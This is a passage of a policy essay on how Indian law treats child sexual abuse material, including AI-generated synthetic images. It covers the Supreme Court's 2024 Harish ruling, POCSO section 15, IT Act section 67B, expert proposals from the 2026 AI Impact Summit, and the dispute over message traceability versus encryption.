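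The Supreme Court strengthened the broader reading in *Just Rights for Children Alliance v. S. Harish*. The case concerned a man in Tamil Nadu whose phone held two videos of child sexual abuse. The Madras High Court had ended his prosecution, ruling that downloading and watching such material in private was not an offence. The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 23 September 2024 and restored the case.

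The judges held that section 15 of POCSO creates three separate offences of storing or possessing this material: failing to delete or report it with the intention of sharing it, keeping it in order to distribute it, and keeping it for commercial gain. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone shared it, and a court can infer the intention from the failure to delete or report. A person can possess material they control without saving a copy, so someone who knowingly watches a video online may possess it. The Court added that platforms must report such material to the Indian police, as well as to the US clearing house, to keep their legal protection.

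The judges interpreted the definition by asking whether an ordinary, sensible person would believe that the image showed a child. A photorealistic synthetic image would easily pass that test. But the videos in the case were not synthetic, so the judges did not have to decide whether a crime can exist without a real victim, and a later court could treat their remark as not binding. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Spotlight 2025* (2025) concludes that the ruling "both clarifies and complicates" the law.

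Bhandari and an opinion writer published by NDTV both worry that wholly synthetic images will increase demand for abuse material. Sankar and Ahad of the Vellore Institute of Technology stress that nobody has to touch a child to make these images. An offence that depended on contact or an identifiable victim would therefore not cover them. PWOnlyIAS's *Digital Child Abuse* notes that Britain treats a computer-made "pseudo image" like a real one, which avoids much of the dispute.

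Indian prosecutors can also use section 67B of the Information Technology Act, which punishes creating, downloading or sharing digital images that depict children in a sexually explicit way. It does not require the image to look real. Together, these laws probably cover photorealistic images of invented children, but it is less certain that they cover drawings and cartoon-like images. Parliament could settle the question by adding one sentence stating that the child depicted need not be real.

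### Other proposals for India

Around the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, an expert group recommended clearer law on AI-generated material. According to Outlook India, the group wanted the law to explain how it distinguishes such material from content that people make themselves. It also proposed a network of countries in the Global South, a "sandbox" for testing child safety tools, a youth advisory council and investment in AI literacy.

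Ajaykumar and Awasthi likewise call for digital literacy and international cooperation. The experts' approach to cooperation is more practical, since a working network needs far less agreement than the UN or Interpol body in Ajaykumar's metaverse brief. The IT ministry was already engaging with the idea. The experts also propose a youth council, which has no counterpart in her work, where adults make the rules for minors. Neither set of proposals specifies who would pay or what penalties companies would face. Childlight (2026) counted fewer than five sessions explicitly about children among the summit's more than 500.

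Two years before Ajaykumar's brief, the Observer Research Foundation (2024) published an essay on child safety that takes a different approach. The essay, in the collection *Raisina Files 2024*, uses CSAM to show how human rights organisations weigh protection against privacy, security and free expression, and it treats these as rights that children themselves hold. Ajaykumar defends privacy and expression for users in general, but her brief presents minors almost entirely as people who need protection.

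Since 2021, India has required large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of child sexual abuse material when a court or the government orders it. WhatsApp challenged the rule that year because complying would mean weakening the encryption that keeps messages private. Tracing could help police find abusers, but weaker encryption would also expose the messages of teenagers seeking help.
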